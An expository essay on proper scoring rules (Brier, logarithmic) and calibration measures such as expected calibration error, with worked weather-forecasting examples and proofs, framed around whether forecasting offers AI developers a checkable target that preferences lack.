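# Proper scoring rules and calibration as a checkable target that preferences are said to lack

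## Forecasts, outcomes and checkable targets

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast. It takes the probability a forecaster gave to an event and whether the event happened, and returns a number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting the probability they actually hold. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the use of such rules by meteorologists, economists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments. The rules also figure in the argument that good forecasting gives AI developers a target they can check and that human preferences do not.

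### One forecast of rain

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. To check the forecast, we need to know what counts as rain. The National Weather Service's *Product Guide* defines the event as at least 0.01 inches of liquid, or of melted snow or ice, at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period. A trace does not count. The agency's public leaflet, *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, says that the period may run from one to twelve hours, and that the percentage is neither the share of the area that will get wet nor the share of the time it will rain. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)* allows other thresholds, such as one centimetre, provided the forecaster specifies the event clearly.

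People interpret the same probability forecast in very different ways. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that phrase meant. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' reading, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time. A few people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain.

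Suppose that on Tuesday a five-minute shower leaves 0.02 inches in the gauge and the rest of the day is dry. The event happened by the official definition, but someone who took the forecast to mean rain for 70% of the day would call the forecast a bad miss. Only criteria written down beforehand can settle the disagreement, not closer observation of the sky. Forecasters say that a question *resolves* when such criteria settle it as yes or no.

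The forecast also has to contain a number. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff estimated that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had roughly a 30% chance of succeeding, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote their report, later said they had expected people to take this as "not too good". Kennedy seems to have taken it as more encouraging. No formula could have scored the phrase afterwards, because nobody had agreed what probability it stood for.

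The *outcome* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On Tuesday it is 1 because the gauge holds 0.02 inches, and it stays 1 whether or not the forecaster, the public or the forecaster's employer likes it. People chose the 0.01-inch threshold and the gauge's location, but they did so before Tuesday, without knowing whom the result would favor.

The last thing needed is a formula to join forecast and outcome. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the two. With $p$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome, it is

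$$(p - y)^2.$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry.

A 70% forecast of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry one, so the 0.09 doesn't show that the forecaster was right. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. One good score also doesn't establish skill, because a person who announces 100% every evening without looking outside would have scored a perfect 0 on Tuesday.

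Forecasts are easier to check over many days. Take a hundred days on which the forecaster said 70%, and assume for simplicity that rain on one day has no bearing on rain on another. If 70% was the correct probability each time, the count of rainy days will fall between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time, and the chance of 50 or fewer is below one in 10,000. Only 50 rainy days would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high. Real wet days come in spells, so in practice it takes more than a hundred days to be this sure. The person who always says 100% also scores badly over many days, because every dry day brings the maximum penalty of 1.

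Waghmare and Ziegel describe comparing two forecasters by averaging each one's scores over the same occasions and preferring the lower average. The occasions have to match because rain is much easier to forecast in a desert than on a changeable coast. Few other subjects have nearly as much data for such comparisons as weather. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million rain probabilities from the National Weather Service and two commercial rivals, all issued within two years.

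### Target, measure and reward

Targets, measures and rewards are easy to confuse. A *target* is what somebody wants, such as forecasts that give the forecaster's best judgement of the weather. A *measure* is what they use to judge success, such as an average Brier score. In machine learning, a *reward* is the number that training repeatedly adjusts a model to increase. A measure that is a penalty, like the Brier score, can serve as a reward if its sign is flipped so that higher is better. People also have rewards in a looser sense, such as pay and promotion.

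An old problem from weather forecasting shows why the difference matters. Suppose a forecaster has to announce tomorrow's temperature as a single number, and privately thinks there is a 40% chance of 10°C, a 25% chance of 12°C and a 35% chance of 20°C. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, recounts the answer that the meteorologists Glenn Brier and Roger Allen gave in 1951: the best announcement depends on how the office keeps score. If the office counts exact hits, the best announcement is the most probable temperature, 10°C. If it averages the size of the errors, the best announcement is the median, 12°C. If it squares the errors before averaging them, the best announcement is the mean, 14°C, even though the forecaster gives that temperature no chance at all. A forecaster who wants to score well will therefore announce a different temperature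 under each measure, while holding the same opinion of the weather.

The National Weather Service tries to avoid rewarding forecasters for their verification scores. Its instruction *Verification* (2022) rules out using the scores as criteria for rating individual forecasters, on the ground that scores by themselves "seldom fully measure the quality of a set of forecasts". No two forecasters face the same run of weather, and rare events are harder to forecast. However, an exceptional score may still count towards an award.

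Other writers have wanted the score to serve as a reward. Norton describes a proposal by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, in which a geologist advises on whether to drill for oil and receives a fee that depends on the geologist's stated probability and on what the drill finds. De Finetti hoped that a well-chosen formula would make honesty most profitable for the geologist.

A measure can be useful even if nobody is paid according to it, but it has to be *operational*, meaning that two people who disagree about everything else would compute the same result. For example, a meteorologist and a rival who thinks the meteorologist is a fraud will get the same average score if they use the same forecasts, gauge readings and formula. They need to settle every detail first, including which version of the formula to use. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and for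 "no rain", so it gives 0.18 where the version above gives 0.09.

Being operational is a modest virtue, because people can agree on the value of a quantity that wasn't worth computing. The number of words in a forecast is operational too, and nobody should want to maximise it. In a good example from the National Weather Service, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be correct but hardly ever useful.

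### Preferences and values

The same 70% forecast can lead sensible people to do different things. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked their respondents how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was a little over 50%. Someone in a new suit might take one at 20%, while someone who often loses umbrellas might wait for 90%. Measuring the rainfall cannot show that either threshold is wrong.

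The difference between them is a *preference*, meaning what a person would choose or says they want. A *value* is what is worth wanting, which may differ from what a person prefers. A town may prefer a stadium to a flood wall, vote for the stadium, and still be mistaken about which was worth having, though philosophers dispute whether there is any fact for the town to be mistaken about. What people say they want also often differs from what they choose.

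The British mathematician I. J. Good opened *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) by observing that what we decide depends on how we value the possible consequences, and that a rational decision also depends on our degrees of belief that each will occur. A probability forecast supplies the degrees of belief and leaves the values to whoever uses it. A forecast without probabilities tends to mix the two. The National Weather Service accepts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when missing it would have very serious consequences. A listener who hears only "fog tomorrow" cannot tell how much of the warning reflects the forecaster's view of the weather and how much reflects concern about missing fog.

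The agency uses gauges and formulas to measure how well its forecasts match the weather. For measuring how much they help people, it suggests user feedback, such as satisfaction surveys, as a partial answer. Unlike a rain gauge, these surveys measure approval. In 2022, the agency said it was in the early stages of finding a more objective measure.

This leads to an argument about AI systems, which can be called *the scoring argument*. The argument is that anyone can check how well a system's beliefs match the world by scoring its forecasts against outcomes, but preferences and values have no such outcomes, so there is no comparable check on whether a system has got them right. The argument relies on several premises, and a reader can accept the claim about beliefs and still doubt the one about preferences and values.

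### Brier and Good

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, published a three-page paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). The idea of giving the chance of rain as a percentage was already old, and Brier cites a 1920 article on it. He was concerned about how grading affected forecasters. Under the existing systems, a forecaster could score better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by announcing what they thought would happen, because working out which forecasts a scoring system rewards is often easier than predicting the weather.

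Brier thought this impossible, or nearly so, to prevent in general, but saw a way out when forecasts are probabilities. For $n$ occasions and $r$ possible classes of weather, he defined

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_{ij} - E_{ij})^2,$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the probability given to class $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong class every time. With two classes it is exactly twice the yes/no version.

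He tried it on ten actual forecasts, made for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who knew that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, but could not tell which, would do best to say 30% every time and would score 0.42. Saying 20% every time would score 0.44. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty on all ten occasions would be correct seven times but would score 0.60. So the score penalises someone who is always certain of the most common outcome, even though that person is usually right, and it rewards knowing how often rain falls as well as when.

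Members of the Bureau's forecast development section had by then used the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier reported some early criticism and attributed much of it to misunderstanding or to the forecasters' disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence. According to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), the National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version of the score for the rain probabilities it had issued nationwide since 1966.

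The other rule that forecasters still use widely is the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel credit to a 1952 paper by Good, *Rational Decisions*. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A 70% forecast of rain scores about 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. The rule differs most from Brier's in how it treats confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance of rain and the day is dry, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its ceiling of 1, and the logarithmic score is 4.61. If the forecast was 100%, the Brier score reaches its ceiling and the logarithmic score is infinite. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open scores its participants with Brier's rule and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

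*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that meteorologists were scoring experts' opinions about rain long before computers produced forecasts. Brier showed that a forecaster who must repeat one number does best with the fraction of occasions on which the event occurs. As Norton points out, a second group of writers soon replaced these frequencies with the forecaster's own beliefs, and used the same algebra to find out what a person really thinks. One of them, John McCarthy, was the first to state clearly the condition that makes this work. He wrote in 1956 that forecasters must get the best expected score by reporting the probability they hold, whatever it is.

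## Why a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities

McCarthy's condition is about the score a forecaster expects before the outcome is known. Let $p$ now stand for the probability of rain that the forecaster privately holds, and $r$ for the probability they report. Any scoring rule attaches two penalties to the report, $S(r,1)$ if it rains and $S(r,0)$ if it stays dry. In the forecaster's own opinion the first has probability $p$ and the second $1-p$, so the penalty they expect is

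$$p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

The rule is *proper* if, for every $p$, no report has a lower expected penalty than $r=p$. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The difference matters because a rule that always gave a penalty of 1 would be proper, even though honest reports would do no better under it than dishonest ones.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

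With the Brier score, the penalty is $(r-1)^2$ if it rains and $r^2$ if it does not. The expected penalty is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
p(r-1)^2 + (1-p)r^2 &= pr^2 - 2pr + p + r^2 - pr^2\\
&= r^2 - 2pr + p\\
&= (r-p)^2 + p - p^2\\
&= (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).
\end{aligned}$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not contain $r$, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The term $(r-p)^2$ is never negative and is zero only when $r=p$. So only the honest report has the lowest expected penalty.

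A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Reporting 90% instead of 70% would cut the penalty from 0.09 to 0.01 if it rains, but raise it from 0.49 to 0.81 if it doesn't. The increase is four times the reduction, and the forecaster thinks rain is only a little more than twice as likely as no rain, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty.

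The logarithmic score needs a little calculus. Its expected penalty is

$$-p\ln r - (1-p)\ln(1-r).$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $r$ is $-p/r + (1-p)/(1-r)$. Setting the slope to zero gives $p(1-r) = r(1-p)$, so $r=p$. The slope is negative for smaller reports and positive for larger ones, so the expected penalty is lowest at $r=p$. For a belief of 70%, the expected penalty is 0.611 for an honest report and 0.765 for a report of 90%.

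### Rules that fail

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome may look like a needless complication. Why not use the gap itself? A forecast of 70% would then cost 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one, and the expected penalty for reporting $r$ would be

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = p + (1-2p)r.$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so its lowest point is always at one end. With a belief of 70%, the expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 51% also does best to report 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the same rule as a reward, called the linear score. The reward is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which for a yes/no event is one minus the gap. They reject the linear score "despite its intuitive appeal". It also rewards dishonest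 reports about quantities. If a forecaster's belief about some quantity follows a bell curve, the forecaster can expect a better score by reporting a narrow flat block around the middle of the curve than by reporting the curve itself.

Another simple rule gives credit only for the right answer. The penalty is 0 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if they reported exactly 50%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this rule is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.30 whether they report 70%, 51% or 100%. The rule gives them a reason to be on the right side of 50%, but no reason to report the exact probability they believe. For the same reason, a system that earns reward only for correct answers gains nothing by stating its doubts accurately.

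The expected penalties for a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain are:

| Reported chance | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute gap | Right answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Adjusting a strictly proper rule can make it improper. Meteorologists often compare a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, to make some allowance for how hard the local climate is to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and an office divides each day's Brier score by the score of a constant 30% forecast. The divisor is 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one, so errors on dry days count more than five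 times as heavily. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% would then get the best expected score by reporting 30%. In practice, offices compute skill from averages over many forecasts, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from this kind of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

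A single recipe produces the Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other proper scoring rule. McCarthy stated it in 1956 for any finite list of outcomes, Leonard Savage developed it in a 1971 paper, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a more general version. McCarthy's statement was not quite right. In a letter to an economist, McCarthy (1981) recalled that a critic had found an error in the case of only two possible weather outcomes. He said he had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue.

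The recipe uses a *convex* function, which is one where a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A hanging chain, for example, forms a convex curve. The function is *strictly* convex if its graph also has no straight stretches. A tangent is a line that just touches a curve, and a tangent to a convex curve never rises above it.

The recipe is easiest to see in a sketch, and easier still with rewards than with penalties. Flip the sign of the Brier score, so that the best result is 0 and the worst is −1. Draw a horizontal axis for the forecaster's belief, from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and plot the curve

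$$G(p) = -p(1-p).$$

The curve starts at 0, falls to −0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and rises back to 0. Its height at any belief is the reward that an honest forecaster with that belief expects. For example, an honest forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects −0.21.

The tangent that touches the curve at 0.9 meets the left edge of the sketch at −0.81 and the right edge at −0.01, which are the rewards for reporting 90% on a dry day and on a wet day. Because expected reward changes linearly with belief, the height of the tangent at each belief is the reward a forecaster with that belief would expect from reporting 90%. At 0.7 the tangent is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to lose 0.04 by reporting 90%. In *Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation on scoring rules, Wu (2025) draws the same construction for an arbitrary convex curve.

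We could have started with any other convex curve. For each report $r$, the two rewards are the heights at which the tangent at $r$ meets the edges:

$$S(r,1) = G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r), \qquad S(r,0) = G(r) - r\,G'(r),$$

where $G'(r)$ is the slope of the curve at $r$. If the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing will do. A dishonest report puts the forecaster on a tangent drawn somewhere else, and that tangent cannot be higher than the curve. So honesty is never beaten. If the curve is strictly convex, each tangent touches it at only one point, and every dishonest report does worse.

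The argument also works in reverse, so every proper rule comes from a convex curve. For any proper rule, we can draw a straight line for each possible report, showing its expected reward at every belief. The best expected reward a forecaster can achieve at each belief is the top edge of these lines, which is always convex for a set of straight lines. Because the rule is proper, the line for a report of 90% touches that edge at a belief of 90%, and likewise for every other report. The curve therefore gives back the rule we started with. The only technical condition Gneiting and Raftery need is that scores are finite, except when an event happens that the forecaster called impossible.

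The gap between the curve and the tangent is the *divergence* between belief and report. For the Brier score it is $(r-p)^2$. For the logarithmic score it is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r},$$

which statisticians know as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A divergence measures how much a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting, and it is not always a distance in the ordinary sense. Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes 70% and reports 90% expects to lose 0.154, while someone who believes 90% and reports 70% expects to lose 0.116. Waghmare and Ziegel write the expected penalty of any proper rule as this divergence plus an *entropy*, the penalty that remains even for an honest report. The entropy of the Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for a belief of 50%.

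Savage also gave the theorem an economic reading, in which every proper rule is equivalent to a share in some business. Suppose a building firm that pours concrete tomorrow would make $3,000 if the day is dry and lose $7,000 if it rains, while not pouring would make nothing. Pouring is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is below 30%. If the firm gives its forecaster 1% of the profit or loss and promises to act on the forecast, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% will not report 40%, because the firm would then not pour and would give up an expected profit of $1,000. But a forecaster who believes the chance is 40% loses nothing by reporting 90%, because the firm doesn't pour in either case.

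Plotted against an honest forecaster's belief, the firm's expected profit falls in a straight line from 3 to 0 as the chance of rain rises to 30%, and then stays flat. This curve is convex but has straight stretches, so the share is a proper rule but not a strictly proper one. Savage wrote that where the curve has "flat places", a person has no positive incentive to distinguish between certain probabilities. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on the last part of Savage's paper, quotes the passage in English.

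Every convex curve gives a proper scoring rule, so there are infinitely many. They differ in how heavily they penalize particular mistakes, and strict propriety doesn't determine which one to use.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem takes four things for granted about the forecaster:

- They care only about their expected score.
- They have no other stake in the outcome, or in how people respond to the forecast.
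- They cannot affect the outcome.
- They gain in proportion to the score, so that an improvement of 0.1 is worth the same to them wherever on the scale it falls.

It is hard to make a forecaster's gain proportional to their score, because people don't usually value money in proportion to its amount. Suppose an employer pays \$100 minus \$100 times the Brier score, and the forecaster values a sum by its square root, so that \$100 is worth only twice as much to them as \$25. If they have no other money to consider and believe there is a 70% chance of rain, their best report is about 65%. Reporting 70% would pay \$91 if it rains and \$51 if it doesn't. Reporting 65% would pay about \$88 or \$58, and this forecaster prefers the smaller spread despite the lower average payment.

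Other stakes can push the report the opposite way. Suppose the same person also runs a café that takes in \$300 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. Their best report is now about 81%, because it pays them more on wet days and so insures them against the café's lost takings. The café would make no difference to a forecaster who values every dollar equally, because its takings don't depend on the report. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) show in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that, in general, the reported probability equals the belief if the forecaster values every dollar equally, but that a scoring rule can otherwise distort the report even when the forecaster has no stake in the event. Without such a stake, the distortion disappears as the payments shrink towards zero.

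That suggests paying very little, but small payments give forecasters little reason to think carefully. The expected Brier penalty barely rises when a report differs slightly from the forecaster's belief. Rounding a belief of 70% up to 75% adds 0.0025, which is 25 cents under the \$100 scheme. In the section that Sono discusses, Savage wrote that larger swings in payment motivate an expert to think carefully, but also to report numbers that depend partly on their attitude to money. He hoped that small or even purely symbolic payments, on top of a normal fee, would be enough.

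A prize for the best score is not proportional to the score. Suppose two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 70%, the one with the lower Brier score on a single day wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If one reports 70%, the other can report 71% and win whenever it rains. The exaggeration raises that forecaster's chance of winning from 50% to 70% and barely worsens their expected score.

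Professional forecasters also care about their reputations. Savage noted that experts have an incentive to "appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy", of retention and promotion, and he thought this complicated every use of proper scoring rules with professionals. An analyst whose manager admires confidence may accept a worse score to sound sure. The choice of scoring rule probably cannot prevent this, because the manager judges the analyst by the report, before the outcome is known.

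Even someone who cares only about the score may not judge a report by its expected score. Many people treat a 1% chance as if it were larger. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that a forecaster who weights probabilities in this way will report the weights instead of their beliefs. We can work back from the report to the belief only if we first find out how the person weights probabilities.

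The derivation treated $p(1-p)$ as fixed because it assumed that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. A forecaster with some power over the event might be tempted to reduce this term by making the event more predictable. Scoring also requires an outcome, and Savage pointed out that a geologist who advises on drilling for oil may never get one. If the geologist is pessimistic and the company takes the advice, nobody learns what was under the ground. Savage thought that giving the geologist a share in the whole business might solve this problem, provided the company adopted the geologist's probabilities as its own.

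### Honest reports of bad beliefs

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster has a definite probability to report. Savage doubted that people usually have one ready. He considered vagueness a major obstacle, and observed that people often greatly revise their first reactions after thinking through the implications. Those who had experimented with scoring rules generally felt that practice helped them reach their own probabilities faster and more accurately. Savage found this promising, but thought it would be hard to test or even state precisely.

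A definite and honestly reported belief can still be a bad one. Imagine a man who is sure that every day brings a 70% chance of rain, in a desert town where it rains on 5% of days. Under the Brier score he expects an average penalty of 0.21, and every other report looks worse to him. His actual average will be about 0.47. The algebra is the same as before, with the real frequency in place of his belief:

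$$(0.70-0.05)^2 + 0.05\times 0.95 = 0.47.$$

His neighbor reports 5% every day and gets an average score of about 0.05. Both report what they believe, and the scoring rule gives neither a reason to lie. We have to compare their scores to find out whose belief is better founded. If he had no neighbor, we could compare his score with the 0.25 that anyone would get by reporting 50% every day.

A forecaster with a bad score can still be useful. Savage described a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually occurs and to nothing else, and remarked that such an expert would be as useful as an omniscient one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict that whatever the expert considered very unlikely would happen.

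Savage's rough rule for choosing between experts was to pick the one whose past opinions would have earned you the most on average if you had acted on them. He did not claim that the rule was objectively valid. He thought it often had much to recommend it when the record was long, but called it silly when the record was short. With no record, the rule leaves every expert tied. Someone choosing between a well-finder trusted by the whole neighborhood and a professor of geology who has never located a well has to rely on judgement.

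Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a forecaster who reports the actual probabilities will, in the long run, outscore everyone else under any strictly proper rule, although the choice of rule can change the order of the other forecasters. Statisticians rely on this fact when they fit a model to data by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best average score on past cases. With the logarithmic score, this is maximum likelihood, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular way of estimating probability distributions. The procedure requires enough outcomes that a lucky model doesn't outscore a good one, but it doesn't require the model to have beliefs or to be honest about them.

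## What calibration measures and what it misses

The man in the desert town who reported a 70% chance of rain every day was honest, but he was not *calibrated*, because it rained on only 5% of days. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. To check this, we group the forecasts by stated probability and calculate the fraction of events in each group that happened. Calibration is perfect if this fraction equals the stated probability in every group.

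Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 definition of calibration, which assumes a "conceptually infinite" run of forecasts because luck affects the frequencies in any shorter run. They also quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Both optimists and pessimists were badly calibrated. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came about 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came about 12% of the time.

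### Four forecasters

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy, discrimination or confidence. *Accuracy* here means the share of cases in which the outcome a forecaster called more likely happened. *Discrimination* is how far a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. *Confidence* is how close the stated probabilities are to 0% or 100%.

Suppose there are 100 events, of which 30 happen.

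- Forecaster A says 30% every time.
- Forecaster B says 90% for 20 of the events, of which 18 happen, and 15% for the other 80, of which 12 happen.
- Forecaster C sorts the events exactly as B does, but says 60% and 40%.
- Forecaster D also sorts them as B does, but says 100% and 0%.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help tell events apart, by identifying 20 that are very likely to happen. C is underconfident and D is overconfident, so neither is calibrated. B, C and D are equally accurate, because each is on the right side of 50% in 86 cases. A is on the right side in 70 cases, because its forecasts are always below 50%.

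In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score that shows what separates these forecasters. Put the forecasts into groups, one for each stated probability. Let $f_k$ be the probability stated in group $k$, $n_k$ the number of events in the group, and $o_k$ the fraction of them that happened. Let $N$ be the total number of events and $\bar o$ the fraction of all of them that happened. Then

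$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The proof reuses the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Within one group, the average score is $(f_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaged over the groups, the first term is the calibration error, and the second is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ minus the spread of the group frequencies around the overall frequency. That spread is the discrimination term, which Murphy called "resolution".

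For B, the group frequencies are 0.9 and 0.15 and the overall frequency is 0.3, so discrimination is $0.2\times 0.6^2 + 0.8\times 0.15^2 = 0.09$. Uncertainty is $0.3\times 0.7 = 0.21$ for everyone, since it depends only on the events.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30% always) | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B (90% or 15%) | 86% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
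| C (60% or 40%) | 86% | 0.068 | 0.09 | 0.188 |
| D (100% or 0%) | 86% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

C and D are miscalibrated and still beat A, though D's logarithmic score would be infinite. Their miscalibration is also easy to repair. Anyone with C's record could turn C's forecasts into B's by replacing each 60% with 90% and each 40% with 15%. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that this kind of repair doesn't require the full record. A procedure with no knowledge of the events can adjust another forecaster's probabilities as they arrive and, in the long run, beat that forecaster's Brier score by the full calibration error. A's forecasts can't be improved this way, because relabeling a constant gives another constant, and separating the likely events from the unlikely ones requires knowledge of the events.

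### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration in machine learning is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which uses the absolute gap instead of the squared gap in Murphy's term. For C, the gaps are 0.30 on 20 events and 0.25 on 80, so the ECE is $0.2\times 0.30 + 0.8\times 0.25 = 0.26$. The ECE is 0.14 for D and 0 for A and B.

Forecasters who use many different probabilities rarely repeat one often enough to have a meaningful frequency. The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and to compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency there:

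$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar f_b - o_b\bigr|,$$

where $\bar f_b$ is the average forecast in bin $b$. Other conventions exist. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes psychologists plotting the frequency in each of ten bins against the bin's midpoint, which would put someone who correctly says 70% every time five points off the line.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 52% chance each, and 36 happen, then gives another 50 events a 68% chance each, and 24 happen. The events the forecaster rated less likely happened more often. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.20 between the forecast and the observed frequency, so the ECE is 0.20. With two bins split at 50%, all 100 forecasts fall into the upper bin. The average forecast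 is 60% and 60 of the events happened, so the ECE is 0.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If A changed the 30% forecasts to 30.01%, 30.02% and so on, each would have its own bin, where the frequency can only be 0 or 1. The ECE would jump from 0 to about 0.42, although no user would notice the change. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed bins don't solve this, because a tiny change can still move identical forecasts to different sides of a boundary.

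ECE is also not a proper score. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Over 1,000 such cases, an honest forecaster who knows every true probability never repeats a number, so the unbinned ECE is at least 1/3 and on average about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 50% gets about 0.013, and one who always says 51%, which is slightly wrong on average, gets about 0.015. Ten bins reduce the honest forecaster's ECE to about 0.025, still nearly twice the ECE from always saying 50%.

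Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never increases the error measured by ECE or the other calibration measures in use at the time, whatever the outcomes, and often reduces it. B's forecasts average 30%, so this replacement would make B's forecasts identical to A's.

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can cheat in a subtler way. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, describe events that come in threes: a fair coin toss, then something certain not to happen, then something certain to happen. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Because the coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time, the honest forecaster usually has a small expected calibration error (ECE), typically about 0.008 after 300 rounds of three events. A strategic forecaster also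 starts with 50%. If the coin lands heads, they say 50% again for the event that cannot happen, and if it lands tails, they say 50% for the event that must. Exactly half of their 50% forecasts then come true, and their other forecasts are all correct, so their ECE is 0.

The Brier score penalizes this trick, averaging 0.083 for the honest forecaster and 0.167 for the strategic one. A proper scoring rule scores each forecast against its own outcome, so errors on different events cannot cancel as they do within the groups that ECE uses.

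### Can a calibration measure reward honesty?

Haghtalab and colleagues asked whether any measure of calibration could avoid this. They call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does best, or nearly best, by reporting them. For it to measure calibration at all, they also ask that it be *complete*, meaning that the average error for correct probabilities shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, and *sound*, meaning that the average error for wrong ones does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, since someone who correctly says 50% for every coin toss always scores 0.25. ECE and its relatives are complete and sound, but all those that Haghtalab and colleagues examined were far from truthful.

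The paper's own measure is a smoothed version of calibration error, computed on a random subset of about half the forecasts and averaged over all possible subsets. In the coin example, the strategic forecaster needs every false 50% to cancel a particular coin toss, which mostly fails when each forecast has an even chance of being left out. Honesty is then optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no strategy can cut the error to less than some fixed fraction of what honesty would give.

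An exact solution exists when the forecaster must submit every forecast before seeing any outcome. Hartline and colleagues draw a random boundary between 0 and 1 and sort the forecasts into two bins, one below it and one above. They subtract each outcome from its forecast, add up the differences in each bin, and square each total. They then add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average over all possible boundaries.

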